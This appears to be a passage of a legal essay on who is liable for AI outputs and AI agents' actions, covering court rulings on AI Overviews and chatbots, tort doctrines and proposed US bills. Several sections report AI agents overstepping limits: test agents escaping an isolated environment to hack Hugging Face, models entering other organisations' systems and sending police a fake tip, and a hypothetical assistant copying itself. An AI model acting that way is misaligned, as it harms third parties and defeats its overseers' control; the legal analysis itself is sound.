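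The second reason, which the court considered more important, is that the overview made claims that appeared in none of its sources. No linked page connected the publisher with the other companies or accused it of frequently changing its name. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about somebody else and did not mention the publisher. This is the strongest evidence that the statement was Google's own, because Google could not have been merely passing on claims that none of the sources made.

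The third argument is that the publisher had no one else to sue, because the law firm had written nothing false about it. If Google had to remove only obvious infringements, a victim would have no remedy for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. This argument depends on the second, however, because when an overview accurately repeats a libel from a blog, the victim can sue the blogger.

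The court also explained why the reasoning of the 2018 ruling did not protect Google. People can find their way around the internet with links alone, so they do not need AI Overviews. Google can also check an overview against the linked pages without contacting whoever wrote them.

The ruling is a little narrower than the headlines suggested. The judges left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained twice. If a complaint is necessary, the position is close to the BGH's 2013 ruling on autocomplete, which also treated the text as Google's own. The Munich court did refuse to limit Google's duty to obvious infringements. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was.

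### "Users can check for themselves"

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check what they read. The court answered with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a front-page statement that readers can understand on its own, even if the article inside would correct their impression. The overview could also be understood on its own, and it contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

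In a statement reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify". The article also cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, in which 91% of the overviews tested were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A user who follows the links will often find nothing that confirms a true answer, so missing support is not a reliable sign that an answer is false.

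### What the publishers did not win

The publishers lost two of their claims, which concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. Google had to prove that the more harmful factual statements were true, but the court did not think this one damaging enough to require that. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and they had not.

They had also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court found that neither overview contained this statement and that readers could at most infer it. This finding is hard to follow, because the judgment reproduces the first overview, which ends by warning, in nearly the same words, of a known scam that does this.

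The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs and each of the two publishers 10%. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The injunction is also preliminary. The publishers relied on a sworn statement to show that they had no connection with the other companies, and a full trial could examine the facts more closely.

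### Doctors Rick and Nick

Two German courts had considered similar claims in September 2025. In a case brought by a surgeon, the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that a false AI Overview could break competition law by obstructing a business. It dismissed the case because the overview was not false, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against the AI company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had wrongly written on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

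The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a simpler case on 12 May 2026, about a company's statements about itself. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its two directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". A chatbot on the company's website answered questions and booked appointments. When asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were, although neither had any specialist qualification. In two other answers, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

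The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law on unfair competition. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it should say. Another company had built and trained it, and the material it used contained nothing false about the directors.

The judges replied that the chatbot was a technical means of talking to customers, not a third party. They compared it to an online contract generator, whose output the BGH had treated in 2021 as the conduct of the company that offered it. Nobody had approved those contracts one by one either. The judges also pointed out that Aesthetify had easily corrected the chatbot after the complaint by adding an instruction to answer neutrally when users asked about specialists and a filter to suppress the word.

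That correction is weaker evidence of control than the judges suggest. A company that can filter out one false answer once it knows about it could not necessarily have anticipated all the others. The judges' alternative argument is better. Even if Aesthetify had only a duty to take care, it should have expected people considering cosmetic surgery to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and it should have tested the chatbot on that question.

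Aesthetify deployed a chatbot that another company had developed. The ruling therefore shows that a business can be responsible for a false answer without having written the software or trained the model. Google both developed and deployed its AI Overviews, so the Munich court did not have to choose between developer and deployer.

The judges did not think these questions were leading, and they left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. They allowed an appeal to the BGH, and *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary published in July by the law firm CMS, lists the ruling as not final.

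On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search summaries because users understand these as summaries of other people's websites. According to Grünecker's description of the decision, the search company merely provided the technical framework. The Berlin court's view of what readers expect conflicts with the Munich court's, although the two courts were applying different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as a convergence, but the Berlin decision makes that conclusion premature.

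### An airline and a radio host

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had rejected an argument much like Aesthetify's. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but according to another page on the airline's website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

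The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. He won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this decision and the Hamm ruling as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed text.

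The American case *Walters v. OpenAI* ended differently, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The judge ruled for the company before trial, on three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI's terms warned of mistakes.
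- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either by negligence or by the stricter standard for public figures.
- He had suffered no damage that he could recover, since the journalist soon realised the answer was false and did not publish it.

The judge did not have to decide whether the sentence was OpenAI's own statement, so the case is weak evidence against the own-statement test. It does show that a claimant who passes the test may gain little, because American defamation law also requires fault, and a company whose model invents something can usually say that nobody there knew about it. The Munich publishers did not have to prove fault, because they wanted an injunction under German law, and they had also told Google about the error.

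The two courts also treated warnings differently. The warnings helped OpenAI because the reader had seen them and doubted the answer. The Munich court found no warning in the overview, but it also held that the chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it, so a small-print warning below each answer probably would not have protected Google.

### A statement that has no author

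Vetrugno describes the Munich court's finding as "authorship rather than retrieval". The court itself said, more carefully, that the overview was Google's own content, attributable to it. The difference matters because the overview probably has no author under copyright law.

The own-statement test depends on whether the company's system composed the text, and the control-over-expression test depends on whether a human determined its form. Google's system composed the overview, but no employee chose the words, and the person searching supplied only a name and a word that Google had suggested. Google is therefore responsible for the overview, but nobody could own copyright in it under United States law. German copyright also protects only a person's own intellectual creation, so the result there would probably be the same. Anyone could reprint the overview without infringing copyright, but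 the publisher might sue them on other grounds.

These results are consistent. Copyright rewards people for choosing how to express something, and nobody at Google made that choice. Liability protects the publisher's reputation, which suffers just as much whether a journalist or a model wrote the accusation. The Munich court's earlier ruling on song lyrics similarly held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's output without treating the company as an author.

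The word "author" can have both meanings in one country. Britain's Defamation Act 1996 defines the author of a statement as its originator, so a British judge might treat a search company as the author of an overview in a libel case. If Parliament repeals the rule on computer-generated works, the same overview could have no author in copyright law.

When the Munich court considered free speech, it had to address the fact that no person had made the statement. It classified the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which the German constitution protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But it gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google thus had to answer for the opinion as its own, but received less protection for it. This is less unfair than it may look, because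 freedom of opinion mainly protects people who have opinions, and the court put more weight on the fact that this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies.

### A quotation, a summary and a tidied letter

Suppose a customer writes in an online review that a bicycle shop sold him a stolen bike, and a search engine quotes that sentence with his name and a link. The search engine has not composed anything. The customer is responsible for the accusation, and the search company needs to act only after a complaint. English law is harsher on a newspaper, which is generally liable for repeating a libel even if it quotes the speaker accurately.

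A quotation can still become the company's own statement if the system changes its meaning. If the customer wrote "I thought they had sold me a stolen bike, but I was wrong" and the system quotes only the first half, the quotation contains an accusation he did not make, even though he wrote every word of it. An invented quotation is an even clearer case, because the customer wrote none of it.

Summaries are a harder case. Google argued that some of its claims about the Munich publisher came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had made those claims its own by putting them into words that did not appear in the reviews. On this view, the search company is responsible if its system turns the review into "The shop sells stolen bikes." The Berlin court's reasoning would favour the company, because users know they are reading a summary.

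The better approach is to treat the summary as the company's own statement, and then ask what the company has stated. "One reviewer says that the shop sold him a stolen bike" is a true statement about a review, whereas "The shop sells stolen bikes" is a claim about the shop, and probably false. Courts may still hold a company responsible for the first sentence, because a true report can spread a damaging rumour, but the company could at least defend it by producing the review.

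Attribution is easier when a tool only reformats a user's words. If the customer writes a letter accusing the shop of theft and asks an AI system to correct the commas and divide it into paragraphs, the system does roughly what a typist would do, and the accusation is still his.

If he asks for a firmer tone instead, the system may turn "You have not refunded me" into "You have stolen my money." The system composed that accusation, so under the own-statement test it is the company's statement. But so far only the customer has seen it, and like the journalist in *Walters*, he knows what happened. The shop's reputation suffers only if he posts the letter where others can read it. He then makes the accusation his own, much as the review site did when it published its altered version of the patient's review. The shop will most likely sue him.

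## Harm done by autonomous systems: liability without authorship

A false summary does harm only through the people who read it, but an AI agent can also do harm directly, because people give it control of things. Suppose a software company develops an agent that runs heating systems, and a management company installs it in a block of flats. The treasurer of the residents' association tells the agent to cut the gas bill. During a cold week, the agent turns off the heating in a flat it has classified as empty. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the stock of the bookshop below.

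Nobody intended this or decided to turn off that radiator. Under the volitional-conduct test, a court would probably attribute the act to nobody. The bookseller may still get compensation, because tort law often makes people pay for harm they neither intended nor did themselves. They may have to pay because they failed to take a precaution, employed the person who did the harm, made a defective product or kept a dangerous animal. None of these rules requires a court to treat the person who pays as the author of the harmful act.

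### The missed precaution

Most claims over AI agents will probably start with negligence, where a court asks whether the defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A person who leaves the precaution out is negligent when B < P × L.

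Suppose the chance of a burst pipe in one winter is 1 in 200 if the agent has no minimum temperature, and a flood costs £40,000. The expected loss is £200. Setting a minimum of 8 degrees would take an engineer ten minutes and cost perhaps £60, including the extra gas, so the management company should have had it done. Paying somebody to check every decision the agent makes might cost £15,000 a winter, so the company is not negligent if it doesn't.

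If the human checker is the only precaution that would have prevented the flood, the bookseller bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Careful drivers already hit people occasionally, but the problem could become much larger with agents, because people use them to avoid checking each decision.

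Negligence also requires that the harm was foreseeable, but the exact way it happened usually need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A frozen pipe is likewise a foreseeable result of telling an agent to save gas, however strange the agent's reasoning. If the agent had instead let the empty flat to a stranger who promised to pay for his own heating, the management company would have a better argument that the result was unforeseeable.

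Courts in Britain and the United States are also generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. If the agent had cancelled a delivery and cost the shop its January sales without damaging anything, the bookseller would probably have no claim in negligence against a company with which she had no contract. Many of the mistakes that agents make with orders, accounts and bookings will cause only financial loss.

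### The employer's control and benefit

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful in hiring and supervising them. Lawyers usually justify this rule on the grounds that the employer controls the work and profits from it, and both reasons apply fairly well to a company that deploys an AI agent.

The employer cannot avoid liability by showing that it had forbidden the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to do this. The company had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. By analogy, telling an agent never to break the law would do little to protect its deployer from liability.

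The analogy between AI agents and employees has a technical weakness. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. A bus driver who hits someone without being careless has not committed one, so the company is not vicariously liable. An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can never commit a tort, and its deployer would never be vicariously liable.

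A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human caretaker would have been careless to turn off the heating in January without checking the flat. Ayres and Balkin favour this sort of objective standard. The Institute for Law & AI worries that lawyers who treat AI actions as human actions will overlook important differences. It would rather give AI agents duties of their own, whose breach could support a claim against the human or company behind the agent. The comparison with a caretaker seems good enough for the heating, but it is less helpful when hundreds of agents take thousands of small steps, none of which would look careless if a person had taken it.

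A court must also decide who the employer is. Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not vicariously liable for the contractor's torts. If the software company runs the agent from its own servers and sells heating management as a service, the management company can argue that it hired a contractor, as it might hire a plumber.

### The defect

A manufacturer is generally liable for harm that a defective product causes, even if the claimant cannot prove carelessness. Liability depends on the state of the product, so a court does not have to reconstruct what the developer's engineers knew. An AI heating agent that turns off radiators without checking whether pipes might freeze seems defective.

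American claimants have had trouble establishing that software is a product. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, writes that American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service. This may be changing. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The article also notes that the idea of a fixed design is hard to apply to systems that change after release, since a chatbot may be safe at launch and harmful later.

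It is also hard to say when an agent is defective. Every copy of a model is the same, so the bookseller can hardly argue that hers has a manufacturing defect. She has to argue that the design is defective, and many American courts will then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. This test is close to Hand's comparison, so the liability may be less strict than it sounds. An agent that makes one bad decision in ten thousand may still be safer than a human caretaker.

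The European Union has settled some of these questions by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise later from its own updates or from its failure to supply a necessary security update.

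The directive makes the claimant's case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant therefore does not need to explain what happened inside the model.

Our bookseller would still lose, because the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the water had also ruined a sofa in a neighbouring flat, the neighbour could claim for it. The directive also excludes purely financial loss. In most member states, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers will probably try this defence, although it is already known that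 AI models in general make unexpected mistakes.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants who, like the bookseller, had to prove fault. It would have allowed courts in some circumstances to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The bookseller therefore has to rely on her own country's law of negligence.

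### The known danger

The rule on animals looks promising for AI agents because it was made for things that act on their own. As with the domestic animals above, liability usually depends on whether the keeper knew that the particular animal was dangerous. If the law regards the whole species as dangerous, the keeper is liable without that knowledge. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame but still held the circus liable.

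Farrar describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI systems in a similar way, by how risky they are and whether someone can be held responsible for them. Low-risk systems with an owner are like Pomeranians, and high-risk systems with an owner, such as one that ranks patients in an emergency room, are like pit bulls. Low-risk systems without an owner are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate. High-risk systems without an owner are like wolves, which people in medieval England tried to eliminate.

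This scheme is useful because it separates danger from ownership, but somebody has to decide which agents are dangerous. That is harder for a general-purpose agent than for an elephant, because the same agent may be harmless when it controls a radiator and dangerous when it has access to a command line. The rule also covers only harm that results from the known danger, so it would not treat an agent known for breaking into computers as a dangerous animal when the agent causes a pipe to freeze.

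### Rules that name a defendant, and one that does not

A company facing any of these claims in California generally cannot avoid liability solely because the AI system acted autonomously. The statute AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies this rule to defendants that developed, modified or used the AI, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026).

The statute does not say who has to pay. According to Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation*, it covers private users as well as businesses and does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the claimant shares the fault or that the defendant took ordinary care. In California, therefore, the bookseller could sue the software company, the management company and the treasurer. None of them could blame the agent, but all three could argue,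 perhaps correctly, that they had taken ordinary care.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach. Before a car can lawfully drive itself, a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must agree to answer for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations, and the regulator can fine it or suspend the authorisation if the car drives badly. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer pays people whom the car injures while driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

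Under the scheme, which the government aims to have fully working in 2027, nobody has to decide after a crash whether the engineer, the manufacturer or the passenger was driving. This is possible because cars already need approval, number plates and insurance. AI agents need none of these, and anyone can start one from a laptop. Legislators could perhaps copy the scheme for agents that control hospital equipment or bank payments, where a regulator already checks who may operate.

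### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models' agents got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports about 17,000 actions in less than two days. An investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used a message board to coordinate it (cited in Davis Wright Tremaine). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

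The agents are easy to attribute to OpenAI, which had developed the models, deployed them and set them the task. But a prosecutor who had to prove that somebody meant to break into Hugging Face would have a very difficult case.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. A company normally has the required intention only if a person whose state of mind counts as the company's has it, and here there may be no such person.

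Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use another clause, which covers recklessly causing damage. OpenAI might well have been reckless, since it had turned down the safeguards of models it knew could hack and had left them a limited connection to the outside. But the clause still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows, so the missing intention remains a problem.

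Prosecutors' best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had not meant to do so much damage, and the program needed no further instructions from him, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's intention was different, because it had told its agents to attack targets in a test, but that difference might not persuade a jury.

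In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a website through an AI assistant and set aside the injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that "whoever" in the statute means a person and that the assistant is only a tool, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court stressed that it was not creating a general rule for AI agents.

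If an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the natural candidate for who accessed Hugging Face, because it was using the agent. Whether OpenAI intended the access is a separate question, just as we would still ask whether a person who hit a neighbour's window with a hammer was aiming at it.

Alston & Bird distinguish cases by what the user knew. If a user tells an agent to hack somebody, his intention is plain, and using an agent does not change that. If he gives a vague goal to an agent that he knows can hack, a court may ask how foreseeable the intrusion was and whether he deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. American courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. If neither the developer nor the deployer could have expected the intrusion, proof becomes very difficult. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations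 during tests because somebody had misconfigured the testing environment. After these reports, a company that runs a similar test will find it harder to claim that it did not consider the possibility of an intrusion.

British prosecutors would have similar trouble. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the defendant to intend to secure access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether the law should contain an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm.

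### Acts for which nobody is liable

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents may do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports his remark alongside a recent example in which Anthropic's models sent the police a fake tip during a test. A person who knowingly sends a fake tip can usually expect to be prosecuted, but the models could have sent this one without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

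Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law, where intent matters most. It is weaker for compensation, since a court can order a careless company to pay without finding that anyone intended the harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already make AI companies accountable in civil courts, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

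The hacking statute lets victims sue only for a violation of the statute, so a lack of intent can defeat a civil claim as well as a prosecution. Hugging Face would then have to rely on negligence. It might prove carelessness fairly easily, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. But if most of its loss was the cost of investigating and cleaning up, a court might regard that loss as purely financial, which would leave the claim in doubt even if OpenAI had been careless and could easily afford to pay.

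The gap matters more because the White House has been relying on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Relying on lawsuits is reasonable only if the law does hold creators liable.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's main terms. An operator (roughly, the deployer or user) would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to take reasonable precautions.

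The test for developers is much easier to meet. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and people are rarely imprisoned for negligence, though Murphy suggested the bill might send executives to prison. Hawley, by contrast, had said his plan would make companies liable for reckless design. The bill would apply directly to the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI plainly knew that its models could hack, but it would not help the bookseller, because she was not hacked.

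Congresswoman Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a draft on 7 October 2026, goes further (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). It would make developers responsible for harm that their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. This would close the gap that Hand's comparison leaves when no precaution was worth its cost. But the software company might then pay for a flood that the management company could have prevented in ten minutes. Deployers would also have less reason to be careful, unless developers could recover a share of the damages from careless ones.

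The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, relies on product liability. According to the sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement from the developer.

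If the developer is in court and solvent, the judge must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system. In the heating case, this would remove the management company from the federal claim, although it was the one that forgot the minimum temperature. The bookseller might still sue the company under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device litigation, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This matters little for software, because its copies are identical.

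Two other drafts take different approaches. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, which would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The other draft is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models when these cause catastrophic harm, on the grounds that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure a loss of that size.

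| Proposal | Who would be liable | What somebody must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Deployer or user | It knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | The agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
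| AI LEAD Act | Developer | A defect, a missing warning or a broken express warranty |
| AI LEAD Act | Deployer | Substantial modification or deliberate misuse, or a liable developer that cannot be made to answer |
| Trump America AI Act | Developer and deployer | Failure in a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Model bill for states | Developer of an advanced model | The model caused catastrophic harm |

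Haykel discusses a fund that would compensate victims quickly, without assigning fault or choosing a defendant. Such a fund would suit the bookseller very well. But unless careless companies have to pay more into it than careful ones, it gives nobody a reason to set a minimum temperature.

### The machine as defendant

The law has sometimes proceeded against the thing that did the harm. In medieval England, an object that caused a person's death was called a deodand, and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown, even if the owner was not at fault. The victim's family had no right to the money. Juries had long been setting low values by the time railways revived the practice. After a crash near Reading killed several passengers on Christmas Eve 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, and in the same year it let the families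 of people killed through somebody's fault sue for compensation.

Ships are a better precedent because the money can go to the victim. Someone with a maritime claim can have a ship arrested and sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that people sued ships without believing they were conscious, because the ship was in the harbour while its owner was often far away or hidden behind other companies.

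Under maritime law, a ship can be liable even when its owner is not. In *The China* (1868), New York law had required a steamship to take on a licensed pilot, whose carelessness caused a collision. The US Supreme Court accepted that the owners had not freely chosen him, but held that the victims could recover from the ship. A similar rule would help someone harmed by an AI agent whose deployer had done nothing wrong. However, the victims could recover only up to the value of the ship, and an AI agent may be worth far less than a ship.

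Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to apply the idea to agents without owners. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. They treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can take apart, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote.

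An entity doesn't need feelings to be a legal person. A company can own property, make contracts and be sued, but the people who run it can still go to prison if they use it to commit crimes. A company also has directors, a registered address and usually a bank account, so a claimant knows where to send a claim.

Claimants may not know which agent to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to having run one of the others.

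Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each action to a human being, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because people often cannot predict or supervise what their agents do. They argue that if a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable.

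Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", which human beings would own and AI systems would run. Like any other company, it would be a legal person. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the corporation and, through it, the owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI systems would need the corporation's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid paying damages.

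The certificate is the more persuasive part of the proposal. A claimant who can trace an agent to a person or company can use any of the ordinary rules. Lawmakers could require certificates without making the agent a legal person, but the requirement would not be easy to enforce, because anyone planning a fraud would avoid it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

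The argument about incentives is more doubtful. An agent that manages a business for years may try to protect its funds, but an agent with a ten-minute task has little to lose. An owner could also give the corporation £50 and a dangerous job, so that victims who sued it could recover no more than £50. People already do this with shell companies, and a corporation that needs no staff would make it cheaper. Arbel and colleagues note that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime. Riedl and Desai would keep responsibility with human beings and the companies that deploy agents. Compulsory insurance would answer part of the objection, but an insurer would then pay the victim, and it could just as well insure the deployer.

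Software can also run in many places at once, so a court that seizes one copy of an agent may leave a thousand others running, whereas arresting a ship stops it from sailing. For the agent that keeps running after its owner is gone, the practical remedy is to freeze its account and order the hosting company to turn off the servers running it. The victim would receive whatever was in the account.

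## Which tests carry over to the actions of AI agents

Nearly every AI agent today has a supplier, a paying customer and a login, so a court usually has several candidates to hold responsible for the agent's actions. Six of the tests that courts and legislatures have applied to machine outputs could help the court choose. Judges and legislators designed three of them to assign credit: the effective-cause, arrangements and control-over-expression tests. These three may not work for assigning blame, because credit and blame differ in at least four ways.

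### How credit differs from blame

A work doesn't need an author. If nobody owns the picture on a birthday card, anyone may copy it, but the customer still has his card. Harm is different because the victim bears the loss when nobody else is held responsible. For example, if nobody is liable for the damage from a frozen pipe, the bookseller downstairs has to pay for her own ruined stock.

But the law leaves many victims in her position, often for good reasons. When lightning burns down a shop, or a driver taking every care hits somebody, the victim's need does not show that any particular person should pay, and insurance can meet the need without attributing the harm to anyone. Accountability, however, includes explaining and correcting as well as paying. A company can usually find out what its agent did, stop it and undo some of the damage. A test for blame should therefore nearly always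 identify a person who can be asked to explain and correct what happened, even if that person turns out to owe nothing.

People also tend to claim credit and disclaim blame, which affects what evidence is kept and who can get it. An artist who wants copyright has to prove what she contributed, so she has a reason to keep her drafts. A person harmed by an agent has to prove what someone else did, but the other party holds the server logs and may hope they contain no evidence of it.

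But records can also clear people. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that a company that can reconstruct its agent's authority and instructions will be far better placed than one that can only say the model behaved unexpectedly. Companies sometimes claim an output as their own to avoid liability for it. *Operational Agency* describes AI developers who argue that their systems' outputs are protected speech, a defence that the judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to accept at an early stage. Companies therefore have mixed incentives, and they decide what to record before an accident, when they cannot know whom the records will help. A test for blame works best if it depends on facts that are recorded anyway, such as who paid for an account, or if the law requires companies to keep the records.

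Unpredictability weakens a claim to authorship, because someone who had no idea what a picture would look like probably did not determine its form. But it does not necessarily excuse harm. A circus, for example, is liable for harm its elephant causes partly because nobody can be sure what an elephant will do.

In a negligence claim, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A company would argue that its agent's unpredictability excuses it, but a company that knows its agent is erratic will find it hard to claim that an erratic act was unforeseeable. This argument against the company is limited, because a lawyer can make any harm foreseeable by describing it vaguely enough ("something went wrong with a computer").

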